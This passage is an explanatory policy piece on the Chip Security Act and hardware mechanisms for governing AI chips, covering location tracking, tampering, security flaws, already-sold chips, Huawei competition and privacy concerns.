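The main American bill on the subject, the Chip Security Act, deals with the location of chips. Legislators introduced it in May 2025 to prevent the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) explains that the draft would accept facility inspections, company statements, or location signals from the chips. These options differ greatly in strength, since the reliability of a statement depends on the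 company making it.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that it could meet them. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when *MIT Technology Review* asked it to confirm Foster's account. His account is still consistent with Ansari's rating of software-based location checks as near-term.

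The act is one of three chip-security bills that legislators may add to the annual defense bill. By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). On December 3, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that Congress was still considering location trackers and other chip measures. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, gave at least a couple of them up to a 65 percent chance of passing.

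Location trackers would help enforce export controls, but they would not stop anyone from linking chips that are legally in place. A company with chips at ten permitted sites could pass every location check while training one model across all of them.

### Objections and replies

Chip security usually protects a device's owner from outsiders, but here the owner may want to disable the mechanism and may have a government's resources. O'Gara and colleagues recommend several layers of defense, some of which would deactivate the hardware if they detected tampering. Ansari argues that the protection doesn't have to be unbreakable, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find, as in nuclear verification. That standard is reasonable for owners who fear getting caught, but much weaker against a government willing to break an agreement openly.

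The mechanisms could have flaws even if no one tampered with them. Researchers have repeatedly found vulnerabilities in SGX, Intel's system for protecting programs inside a processor. A flaw in a licensing system could also let an attacker shut down chips that hospitals or banks rely on. Proponents would keep the security-critical part small, prove mathematically that its most important software works as intended, and publish the design so outsiders could look for mistakes. These precautions would reduce flaws but could not rule them out.

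Chips already sold are a more immediate problem. The world has about 20 million leading AI chips, and manufacturers keep making more that lack these mechanisms. O'Gara and colleagues therefore favor measures that software updates could add to existing chips, using security features that some of them already have. Such updates would be easiest where owners cooperate. Slow networks between pods also work with existing chips, but only at sites that inspectors can visit.

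An American requirement would not cover chips that Huawei designs and sells, and buyers would have a reason to prefer those to chips that a foreign government could switch off. Ansari considers remote disabling politically speculative because many countries would not accept it. One proposed remedy is to require several governments to consent before anyone can disable a chip, though nobody has worked out the details. The think tank CNAS (2024) proposes exempting chips with approved safeguards from new export restrictions. This could encourage companies that want to sell abroad to add safeguards, but it gives Huawei no reason to do so.

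Owners also worry about privacy, since a chip that reports to a regulator could leak trade secrets or help a government watch its citizens. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge both risks and want the chip to share only a few facts, such as a signed count of operations. They would apply the mechanisms only to high-end data center AI chips, which made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023. A count or a location reveals far less than the code and training data that the proposed treaty's inspectors would examine. But checking location over the internet conflicts with the practice of some data centers, which stay offline to protect their models.
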